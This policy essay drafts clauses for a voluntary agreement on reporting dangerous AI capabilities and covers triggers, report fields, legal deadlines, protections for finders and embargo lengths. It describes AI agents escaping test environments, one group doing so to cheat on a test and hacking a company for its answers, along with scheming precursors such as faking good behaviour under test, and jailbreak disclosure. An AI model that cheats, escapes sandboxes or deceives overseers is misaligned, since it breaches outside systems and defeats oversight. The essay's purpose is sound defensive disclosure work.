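The second sentence matters because models don't succeed every time. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an exercise on each independent attempt, a single attempt will miss the capability 95% of the time. The chance of at least one success after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. An attacker can keep trying until they run out of money. Without a minimum number of attempts, a company could stay below the threshold by testing less.

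A fixed threshold is easy to enforce because an auditor can compare the test results with the annex. However, it misses anything the exercises do not measure and any improvements after the test. Suppose a model completes two exercises in March, and in June a customer connects it to better software tools that would let it complete six. The developer has no result above the threshold, so it owes no report. A duty to retest after major changes would help, but only with changes the developer knows about.

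### Earlier warning levels

Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that developers should start reporting well before a model becomes dangerous. They divide each dangerous capability into *precursory capabilities*, simpler skills that the dangerous act requires. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers use event trees to map how an accident could develop. Pistillo and Stix compare these capabilities to the skills needed to rob a vault. A thief has to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires good hand-eye coordination.

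They arrange these skills in zones that lead towards a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's. In the early zones, the model can reason about itself and recognise that people can affect it. Further along, it can work out that it is less likely to succeed if people discover its goals. Later still, it can hide its abilities or fake good behaviour during tests, and in the last zone it can do so undetected. Developers would report each precursory capability when they first identified it, before releasing the model. The government body receiving the reports would increase its security as the model approached the red line.

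For cyberattacks, a drafter might use four levels: exploiting a known vulnerability in practice software, finding an unknown one, combining several to enter a defended test network, and doing so without setting off its alarms. The clause could then read:

> The Finder shall send a report when one of its models first reaches a higher level in Annex C than any model it has already reported. The Finder shall test for every level at least once every 30 days during training and again before release.

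Reporting at several levels gives defenders more time than a single threshold does, and a report about a lower level reveals less if it leaks. But the levels need regular revision. Almost any current AI agent has some of the early skills in the scheming example, such as the ability to achieve goals, and the best models already find unknown software vulnerabilities. The first two cyber levels are therefore useful mainly for smaller developers and for models that anyone can download.

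Warning levels also depend on skills building on one another in a known order. The protein-design tools in Microsoft's study helped disguise toxins from DNA screening, but they could not guide a beginner through laboratory work. Biological warning levels designed for chatbots would probably have put these tools at the bottom. A model can also jump several levels between two tests, so that the parties learn of the early warning signs and the danger at the same time. Pistillo and Stix offer their example only as an illustration, so the parties would have to develop the levels for each subject themselves.

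### The finder's judgement

The third trigger relies on the people who see the results:

> The Finder shall also report any result that gives its testing staff reasonable grounds to believe that a model could help cause serious harm, even if the result meets no other trigger. Any member of the testing staff may send this report directly to the Coordinator.

This clause covers dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the annexes, including the protein-design case. It is also the hardest to enforce, because the coordinator would have to show what the staff knew and what they should have concluded from it. A company about to release a profitable model has a reason to interpret a worrying result generously, so the clause's second sentence lets staff report without their managers' approval.

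Staff cannot judge whether to report an incident they haven't noticed. Models that Anthropic was testing broke into other organisations' systems as far back as April 2026, but its staff found out only in late July, when they audited their cybersecurity tests, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

An agreement should probably include all three triggers and require a report as soon as any one of them is met. The fixed threshold sets a minimum that an auditor can check, the warning levels give earlier notice of dangers the parties understand fairly well, and the judgement clause covers the rest.

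### What a capability report contains

An appendix to the 2024 proposal lists what O'Brien and colleagues think each report should include:

- the name and address of the developer, and of the evaluator if it is a separate organisation
- information that identifies the model, ideally in a standard format
- how sensitive the report is
- every evaluation of dual-use capabilities during training and before release, with the results, the scale of the safety testing and who took part
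- current and planned measures to reduce the danger, including up-to-date plans for responding to an incident
- the computing power used to train the model, including the training time, the type and number of chips, how they were networked, where they were and who supplied them

The reports leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and the techniques used to train and fine-tune it (adapt it through additional training). This information is commercially sensitive, and someone who stole it could use it to build a competing system. Some reported details, such as the names of individual testers, also need not go beyond the coordinator or the agency leading the response.

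Excluding these secrets makes sense, but excluding fine-tuning techniques creates a practical problem. A tester may discover a capability only after fine-tuning the model to stop it refusing requests. Defenders need to know whether that work took one person an afternoon or a team several months. The report can give the time, cost and skill required without describing the method, which defenders do not need.

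The list also omits facts that a defender would want early, such as when the finder made the discovery, who else knows about it and who might be able to reduce the danger. The details about chips and data centres belong in a separate attachment for the coordinator, because they are of little use to a water utility and could help a thief locate the model.

The US government's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025, includes a checklist for companies that voluntarily tell the agency about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one. It covers how the company detected the problem, which systems are affected, what technical traces an attacker left and what the company has done in response. Senders can limit onward sharing with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that runs from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The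 checklist works well for a model flaw or an intrusion, but less well for a dangerous capability that a developer finds in its own laboratory, where there may be no attacker, no victim and nothing wrong with the system.

The standard AI flaw report, which Longpre, Appel and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed for outside researchers, who could complete it without inside knowledge. It covers the system and version, a description of the flaw, when it appeared, how to reproduce it, how serious and widespread it is, and who might be affected. If someone has already been harmed, the form has additional questions about what happened. The 2024 list, by contrast, includes details of chips and response plans that only a developer would have.

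The best solution is a short common form with attachments for different finders. The common part can follow the flaw report, with a sensitivity label like the playbook's. Developers would add their full test results and computing details later. A first notice from an imaginary developer might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Larkspur AI security team, with a 24-hour telephone number |
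| Model | LK-7, version of 3 March; unreleased; only Larkspur has the weights |
| Sensitivity | Named recipients only |
| Trigger | Annex B, fixed threshold: 3 of the 10 exercises completed |
| Most serious result | The model took control of a simulated water treatment plant in 4 of 20 attempts, with no human help after the first instruction. Larkspur's previous model failed all 20 |
| Time of discovery | 9 March, 16:00 |
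| Effort required | Widely available tools and about $300 of computing per attempt |
| Uncertainties | The simulation lacks some alarms that real plants have |
| Who knows | 11 employees and one contracted evaluator |
| Action so far | Larkspur has restricted access to the model and postponed its release |
| Who could help | CISA and the utilities that use this type of controller |
| Related reports | Larkspur has told the controller's manufacturer about two software vulnerabilities |
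| Next update | Full test results and computing details by 23 March |

Four successes in 20 attempts is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. A real plant may also be harder to attack than the simulation. Still, utilities know enough to start checking their controllers, and waiting for a more precise figure would take time they need. The notice leaves out the prompts and Larkspur's tool setup, so a thief who obtained a copy could not reproduce the attack from it. The thief would still learn that LK-7 is worth stealing.

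### Deadlines in existing law

Several laws already require AI companies or software makers to report certain events within a fixed time. The table gives the first deadline under each law.

| Rule | What a company must report | First deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
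| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | For the 72 hours, when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the company becomes aware of the model's involvement |
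| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | When the manufacturer becomes aware of it |

The California figures come from Counsel Stack's copy of the law, and the New York ones from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Illinois has a similar law. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

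Most of these deadlines start only after something has gone wrong. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises California's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's definition is very similar. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

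Larkspur's result would probably not be a critical safety incident in either state, because testers told the model to attack a simulated plant and nobody was hurt. The Cyber Resilience Act would require the controller's manufacturer to report the two vulnerabilities only if attackers were already exploiting them.

Some other duties come closer to capability reporting. Both states require large developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In Europe, companies that sign the code also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of its release. Neither is fast enough for a utility that needs to repair its controllers.

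The AI Act also gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has "high-impact capabilities". Pistillo and Stix consider even this too late for the recipients to respond effectively. The notice mainly establishes that the model belongs in the law's strictest category. Since the usual test is how much computing power went into training, a company can give notice without describing any particular danger.

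### Whether federal law has displaced the state rules

Federal law has not displaced the state reporting rules so far. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute. The December 2025 order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so a court could still strike down a particular rule. But California's deadlines still bind developers, despite the administration's opposition.

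Congress may change this through the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law and to expand incident reporting, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, but Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the new version's chances there.

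California's rules may also become stricter. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September to recommend, by 16 November, how to make companies report a wider range of incidents. The agreement should therefore refer to each law "as amended" and list the current reporting deadlines in an annex.

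### Deadlines for the agreement

The agreement's own deadlines should be short for a first notice and longer for the complete report:

> The Finder shall send a first notice within 24 hours if someone is already exploiting the capability or flaw, or if lives are in imminent danger, and within 72 hours in all other cases. It shall send a full report within 14 days and an update at least every 30 days until the Coordinator closes the case. These periods start when anyone testing the model for the Finder, including a contractor, knows enough to reasonably believe that a trigger has occurred.

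The 24-hour and 72-hour limits match deadlines that many developers already have to meet, so their staff can follow one routine. The last sentence adapts New York's rule, which is clearer than California's. A company in California might argue that it did not "discover" an incident until its lawyers finished reviewing it. Including contractors prevents a developer from gaining time by having another company run its tests.

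The 72-hour limit is too long for some cases and unnecessarily short for others. A jailbreak that is spreading on social media needs attention the same day, while a small rise through the lower warning levels could wait two weeks. The annex can set different times for different triggers, but too many categories would leave staff arguing over which one applies. How quickly the coordinator has to act is decided separately, by how it ranks reports by urgency.

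### Avoiding conflict with legal duties

A contract cannot excuse a company from a duty imposed by law. New York's act states that its duties are in addition to those under other laws. The agreement should make the order of priority explicit:

> Nothing in this agreement delays, limits or replaces a report that the law requires. A party may give an authority any information that the law requires, even if the information is under embargo.

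Without this clause, a developer that had promised to keep a finding private might think it had to break either the contract or the law. The clause also makes clear that telling the coordinator does not count as telling the state. California and New York both allow a developer to meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter, but a private agreement does not qualify. Even under an approved federal scheme, a developer must send New York a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to federal authorities.

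Developers will also worry that a voluntary report could be used against them as an admission of a legally reportable incident. The agreement can reduce this risk by stating that a report is not an admission, and by asking finders to describe the facts without giving them a legal label. "The model reached an outside server at 14:10" is more useful to a defender than "a critical safety incident occurred", and it leaves the legal question open. But if the facts meet the legal definition, the company still has to report them, whatever it calls them, and the agreement does not bind a regulator that did not sign it.

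Receiving a report can also create a duty to report. Suppose Larkspur warns a competitor that attackers have used the competitor's model to shut down a power station. The competitor is now aware that its model was involved, so its two-day deadline under the EU code may have started. The coordinator should therefore record exactly when it delivers each report. Some companies might prefer not to receive such warnings, which is a good reason to require every party to keep a staffed contact point.

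### When one event needs several reports

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains how the cases differed. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape the test environment, then entered the systems of a company that had the answers. That company detected the intrusion itself.

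In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an outside company had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had instructions to attack fictional targets but instead attacked real organisations, three of them according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic found no sign that its models were trying to cheat, and the models did not use any previously unknown vulnerabilities.

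The OpenAI case was both a capability finding and an incident, and it also involved a software vulnerability and a possible model flaw. Each part needs to reach different people:

| What happened | Type of report | Who needs it first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke out of a test environment and into a company without being told to | Capability report | The coordinator, then organisations that similar agents could attack |
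| The test environment had an unknown vulnerability | Software vulnerability report | Whoever maintains the software |
| Agents broke the rules of a test to get a better result | Model flaw report | Developers whose models might do the same |
| Agents entered another company's systems | Incident report | The affected company, then any authority whose threshold the event meets |

Anthropic's case was mainly an incident. Testers had asked the models to hack something, so the attempt was unsurprising, and the main failure was in the test environment. The case could still justify a capability report, because breaking into a real organisation is stronger evidence of what a model can do than success in a simulation.

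The parties can give the event one reference number and attach a separate report for each part of it. The agreement should state that the parties must not delay one report to wait for another. In OpenAI's case, whoever maintained the test environment's software would need to start on a fix before anyone had worked out why the agents cheated.

These cases also show how much the law leaves out. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the OpenAI case below SB 53's reporting threshold. The decision is understandable, since there were no reported deaths or injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion. The category for models that deceive their developers seems closer to what happened, but it requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and whether the case met that requirement is debatable.

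OpenAI itself has called on California to amend the law and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement the law, argues that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. An agreement does not have to wait for new legislation, because its annex can list as reportable any case in which a model under test reaches a system outside the test environment.

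A lower threshold would not have brought the Anthropic cases to light sooner. The earliest took place in April, but nobody at Anthropic or the affected organisations knew about it until July. If deadlines started on discovery, the company could have reported that event three months after it happened and still met the deadline. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found the intrusions because it started looking, and that nobody knows how common such events are.

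The agreement therefore needs a duty to look:

> The Finder shall check the network records of every test of offensive cyber skills within 7 days. If a model has reached an outside system without permission, the Finder shall tell the system's owner and the Coordinator within 24 hours of finding out.

Anthropic's audit covered 141,006 test runs, far too many for people to read. But software can do most of the checking, because a test environment that is supposed to be offline should not send any traffic to the internet. The duty to tell the system's owner is just as important. In the Anthropic cases, the intruders took passwords and other credentials from two of the organisations, which could not replace them until they knew about the theft.

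## What finders promise and what protects them

A developer, an evaluator it hires and an independent researcher might all discover the same dangerous capability, but they take different risks by reporting it. The developer may have to postpone a profitable release. The evaluator may lose a client, and the researcher may lose an account or face legal threats from the developer. One agreement can cover all three if it sets different terms for each.

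| | Developer | Hired evaluator | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Include results that count against the model | Write its own report, which the client may comment on but not edit | Give the number of attempts and successes, with dates |
| Completeness | Send everything the annex requires, in stages | Send all its results; the client adds what only it knows | Send what they have, with no duty to investigate further |
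| First notice | Within 24 or 72 hours | The same, to the client and the coordinator together | Within 7 days of confirming the result |
| Secrecy | Publish nothing during the embargo, including in advertising | Publish nothing during the embargo | Publish nothing during the embargo, but may tell other affected developers |
| Further testing | Only in a secure environment | Only within the scope of its contract | Stop once there is enough evidence to show the problem |
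| What they receive | Limits on how others use the report, a reply by a set date, a chance to correct mistakes before publication and the right to publish later | Payment whatever the result, a direct route to the coordinator, a reply by a set date, credit and the right to publish later | Safe harbour (a promise not to punish them if they follow the rules), a reply by a set date, credit and the right to publish later |

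Researchers get more time to send the first notice because they have no staff on call. Any finder who notices a mistake in a report should send a correction through the coordinator within two working days, so that it reaches everyone who has the faulty version.

### The developer that tests its own model

A report can delay a launch and creates a written record that the company knew about a danger. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warn that such a record could later help people who sue the company for negligence. A cautious company may therefore prefer not to look closely at an awkward result.

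O’Brien and colleagues want penalties for companies that fail to report or report inaccurately, and a way to check that reports are complete. A voluntary agreement has few penalties available. The coordinator could expel the company, but defenders would then lose its reports altogether. It is more practical to change who makes the decision:

> The Developer shall appoint a reporting officer who has no responsibility for the model's sales or release date. The officer shall decide whether a trigger has occurred and shall send the report without needing anyone's approval. The Developer shall not release the model until 72 hours after the Coordinator has received the first notice.

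Developers will probably object most to the 72-hour wait, but it is a short delay for a launch that took months to prepare, and it gives the coordinator time to ask questions before the public can use the model. The embargo also has to cover marketing, because a launch announcement that advertises a model's hacking skills can give attackers as much information as a leak.

The reporting officer is still an employee, and a determined management can put pressure on one person. Testing staff can already go directly to the coordinator under the judgement clause, but other staff and contractors need the same right, and all of them need protection from retaliation:

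> No contract, policy or instruction prevents the Developer's staff or contractors from telling the Coordinator about a finding that this agreement covers. The Developer shall not dismiss, demote or sue anyone, or withhold their pay or shares, for making such a report in good faith, even if they were mistaken. The Coordinator shall not reveal the person's identity without their consent unless the law requires it. Staff and contractors may enforce this clause themselves.

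The clause's last sentence is included because employees don't sign the agreement and might otherwise have no right to rely on its promises. The clause permits reports only to the coordinator, so the company does not have to accept the risk of its secrets reaching the press. But the clause cannot guarantee anonymity. In the Larkspur example, only 11 employees and one contractor knew about the finding, so managers could easily guess who had reported it. The ban on retaliation is therefore more useful than the promise of confidentiality.

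### The evaluator it hires

An evaluator gets access to a model from its developer, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and hopes to be hired again. It therefore has good reasons to describe findings mildly and let the developer decide what to do next. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

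O’Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which academic researchers test a biological design tool before release and find that it can produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses. The researchers tell the company first. If no law requires the company to pass the finding on and it fails to do so, they go to the coordinator through a whistleblowing channel. The trouble with this order is that the researchers have to wait, decide that their client has behaved badly, and then in effect accuse it. If every report goes to both recipients at once, the evaluator accuses nobody and the coordinator hears sooner:

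> The Evaluator shall send each report to the Developer and the Coordinator at the same time. The Developer gives up any right to prevent this, including any right under contracts it signed before this agreement. The Developer shall not withhold payment or end the Evaluator's contract because of a good-faith report.

The clause works only if the developer has signed the agreement. Otherwise, the evaluator needs the same exception in its own contract. The clause also can't make a client hire the evaluator again.

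#### When they disagree about severity

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle a disagreement between a developer and its evaluator about how serious a finding was. Cybersecurity offers several approaches, including Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, under which the company generally accepts the maintainers' severity ratings for flaws it finds in other people's software. This is reasonable for a small open-source project, whose maintainers know the code best. It would be a poor rule for an AI developer rating its own model, because a low rating protects the developer's reputation and release date.

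Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the coordinator publishes its own assessment along with any statement from a vendor that disagrees. That is fair to both sides, but it helps only once the matter is public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an independent panel to settle disputes about AI flaws. It notes that the system for numbering software vulnerabilities already has an appeals process, in which the non-profit MITRE makes the final decision.

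A panel takes time to meet, so the agreement also needs a rule for the meantime:

> If the Developer and the Evaluator disagree about severity, each shall send the Coordinator its rating and its reasons. The Coordinator shall act on the higher rating until a panel of three experts, none of whom works for either party, decides. The panel shall decide within 10 working days. The Developer shall keep the tested version of the model available to the panel until then.

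Acting on the higher rating will sometimes waste defenders' time, but acting on the lower one could leave them unprepared. The final sentence addresses a problem that Cattell and colleagues describe. Companies run most of their models on their own servers and can change them without users noticing. Outsiders can then no longer reproduce the original result.

The panel also needs a written scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers rate jailbreaks by unpublished criteria, so a top-severity finding at one company may barely interest another. They welcome the published framework for rating cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and want equivalents for other dangers. They also suggest that if a company overrules an independent expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision and the company should include it in published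 statistics. This would be useful for developers that insist on the final say.

### The independent researcher

Testing a model without a contract may itself break the developer's rules. Terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and looking for harmful outputs usually violates the usage policy. The most detailed response is a 2025 proposal by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors at Stanford, MIT and other institutions. It has separate measures for researchers, developers and a new coordinating body.

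Researchers would follow a checklist for testing in good faith and submit the standard flaw report. For flaws in a model's outputs, they would also include statistics on how often the bad output appears. Cattell and colleagues explain that one bad output is often not enough. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly useless, but a reliable way to get past the filter is valuable. Some outputs are so dangerous that a single one matters, but even then the developer needs to know how many attempts it took to produce.

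Developers would publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there was evidence that they had broken those rules. They would accept anonymous reports, keep in touch with the researcher while working on a fix, and reward reports about safety as well as security. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could help, including data suppliers, app makers and the sites that host models. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. Without a shared date, a researcher who publishes after one company has fixed its model exposes any other company whose model has the same flaw.

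Part of the centre now exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The tool depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

#### What developers offer now

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main criticism is that researchers still have no reliable way to report a safeguard failure. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The two also tried Google's reporting tools and found a "thumbs-down" button and a legal complaint form, neither of which let them describe how a jailbreak worked. They say Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability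 programmes. Google says it does so because such problems need long-term work by several teams. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even problems it has already fixed. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

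Both authors have a personal stake, since one had his report ignored and the other runs an organisation that developers hire. They also slightly overstate the gap. Anthropic's *Public vulnerability reporting* page links to a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. OpenAI has a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that are not conventional security flaws, although SecurityBrief UK reports that some general content-policy bypasses are out of scope. But they are right that a researcher's options depend on which company made the model and what kind of harm the jailbreak enables, and that the secrecy terms are strictest for weapons, where other developers and the government most need to know.

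Publication rights are also weaker than they appear. In its bug bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to tell nobody about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. Unless the company has a deadline to answer, it can block publication by not replying. In their guidance for software suppliers, CISA and partner agencies oppose blanket non-disclosure agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*. TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* explains that the agencies also suggest acknowledging reports within two to three business days and having dedicated staff, separate from customer support, assess them.

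An agreement could combine these protections:

> The Developer shall not sue a researcher, close their account or ask the authorities to prosecute them for good-faith testing that follows Annex D, even if the testing breaks the Developer's terms of service. The Developer must prove any claim that a researcher broke Annex D. The Developer shall acknowledge a report within 3 working days and say within 15 days whether it accepts the finding. The researcher may send the same report to the Coordinator and to any other affected developer, and may publish when the embargo ends, whether or not the Developer has replied.

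Under Annex D, researchers would use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop once they can demonstrate the problem and never carry out a model's instructions for making a dangerous substance. The annex should also specify what they may eventually publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. That seems a fair compromise, since researchers can get public credit without publishing harmful details.

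The clause protects researchers only from developers that sign the agreement. It doesn't bind prosecutors or another company whose systems the researcher enters by mistake.

### How long the embargo should last

Cybersecurity organisations set publication deadlines largely to make vendors act. CERT/CC has found that researchers who see no responsible route to disclosure often publish on their own to force a fix. The main deadlines are changing quickly, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) and Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. The table covers vulnerabilities that each organisation reports to others.

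| Organisation | Usual time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | Shorter if attackers are using the vulnerability; longer if the fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system |
| Google Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers (Help Net Security) | 90 days, with or without a fix; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | A separate Google policy if attackers are using it; rare extensions for hardware |
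| Anthropic | 90 days now; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if critical or high severity and 45 if not, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner | 7 days if attackers are using it; a 14-day extension if a fix is on its way |
| OpenAI | No fixed period; usually waits for the vendor's consent | May publish without consent if attackers are using it or the vendor does not act |

Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening their deadlines because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same vulnerability during the embargo. Evidence from people who receive reports gives this reasoning some support. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023,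 although part of that increase must come from a rise in reports overall. Neither figure measures how often attackers find the same bugs, but attackers can use similar tools.

The case against shorter deadlines is that maintainers cannot keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. The true rate is somewhat better, because many reports were recent and some of those without outside review may be false alarms. Still, a strict 30-day deadline would make many vulnerabilities public before they were fixed. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

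Anthropic has struggled to apply its 90-day limit. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed the deadline without publication. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious bugs that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

The organisations also disagree about whether severity should affect publication dates. Project Zero ignores it because a bug's severity affects how much damage attackers can do but not how likely they are to find it. That is true, but greater potential damage is a reason both to hurry the vendor and to delay publication until there is a fix. Severity should therefore determine how soon the coordinator alerts people, and have less influence on the publication date.

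For an agreement that includes utilities and other organisations with systems that are hard to update, CERT/CC's 45 days is a sensible starting point:

> The embargo on a software vulnerability ends 45 days after the first report, or after 7 days if attackers are already using it. The embargo on a model flaw ends after 30 days. The Coordinator may extend either period once, by 14 days, if a fix is nearly ready. The parties may then publish what the problem is and how to reduce the risk. They shall wait another 30 days before publishing instructions for exploiting it.

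Model flaws get less time because a developer can usually update a model on its own servers without waiting for users to install anything. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't recall the flawed copies, so the rule for capabilities below fits better. The clause also specifies what the parties may publish at each stage, because the word "details" alone can lead to disputes. VulnCheck complained that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy appeared to contradict itself on when the company would release details.

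### Capabilities that no patch removes

A fixed publication deadline works poorly for most capabilities because there may be no vendor to pressure and the description can remain useful to attackers for years. In the protein-design case, the screening patch took ten months, so a 90-day deadline would have made the weakness public about seven months before the patch was ready.

Unlimited secrecy is not a good answer, because someone hostile may discover the same capability. If the chance of that is 10% each month, it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, within three months and about 65% within ten. The 10% is invented, but any steady risk adds up in this way. An embargo with no end also lets a developer hide an embarrassing result and gives slow defenders no reason to finish their work.

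The agreement can instead set a fixed date for reviewing the embargo and require the coordinator to justify any extension:

> The embargo on a capability report lasts 90 days. The Coordinator may renew it for up to 90 days at a time if it tells the parties in writing what protective work remains and who is doing it. After one year, each renewal also needs the approval of the panel that settles severity disputes. When the embargo ends, the parties may publish a summary of the capability and how to reduce the danger. Without the Coordinator's agreement, nobody may publish prompts, designs or tool setups that would help someone reproduce the capability.

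The coordinator should end the embargo early if the capability becomes public or if anyone can download an equally capable model. By then, secrecy mostly keeps the information from defenders who have not yet heard. While it lasts, the embargo should never stop the coordinator from warning someone who can help.

Project Zero has tried early, partial disclosure for software vulnerabilities. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team would publish the vendor's name, the affected product and the date the disclosure deadline would expire, but no technical details. The same notice would be risky for an unreleased AI model, because it could show thieves which model to target. Every three months, the coordinator could instead publish the number of open capability reports, without naming developers or subjects.

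Finders who must stay silent for a year will worry about losing credit for the discovery. They could copy the method Anthropic uses in its public ledger of vulnerabilities. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the report. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, but once the report is published, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed since. A finder should add a long random string to the report before calculating the hash, because an attacker could otherwise test guesses about a short or predictable text until one produced the same code.

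## What the coordinator promises

Once a report arrives, the coordinator decides who hears about the danger and how soon. The skeleton agreement lists its main duties but gives no deadlines. The rule on releases supplies an outer limit. A developer may release its model 72 hours after the coordinator receives the first notice, so defenders who need to prepare before then must hear within three days. A workable timetable might be:

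| Duty | Time after the report arrives |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report and give it a case number | 4 hours |
| Check that it is plausible and rank it | 24 hours |
| Alert the first recipients | 36 hours, or at once in an emergency |
| Tell the finder the ranking and who has the report | 48 hours |
| Update the finder on what defenders are doing | Every 30 days until the case closes |
| Delete the report | 30 days after the case closes |

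### Receiving and checking a report

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* is a good model for the first steps of reporting. Reporters can use a pseudonym, send encrypted email and write comments that CERT/CC does not pass to vendors. They receive an acknowledgement with a tracking number, and those with an account can follow the case. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* also accepts anonymous reports, but warns that anonymity limits how much a reporter can take part in later discussions.

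Under the form's terms, CERT/CC gives vendors the reporter's contact details unless the reporter objects. That default would be dangerous in an AI scheme, where an employee who reports a capability in their employer's model needs their details withheld unless they agree to share them.

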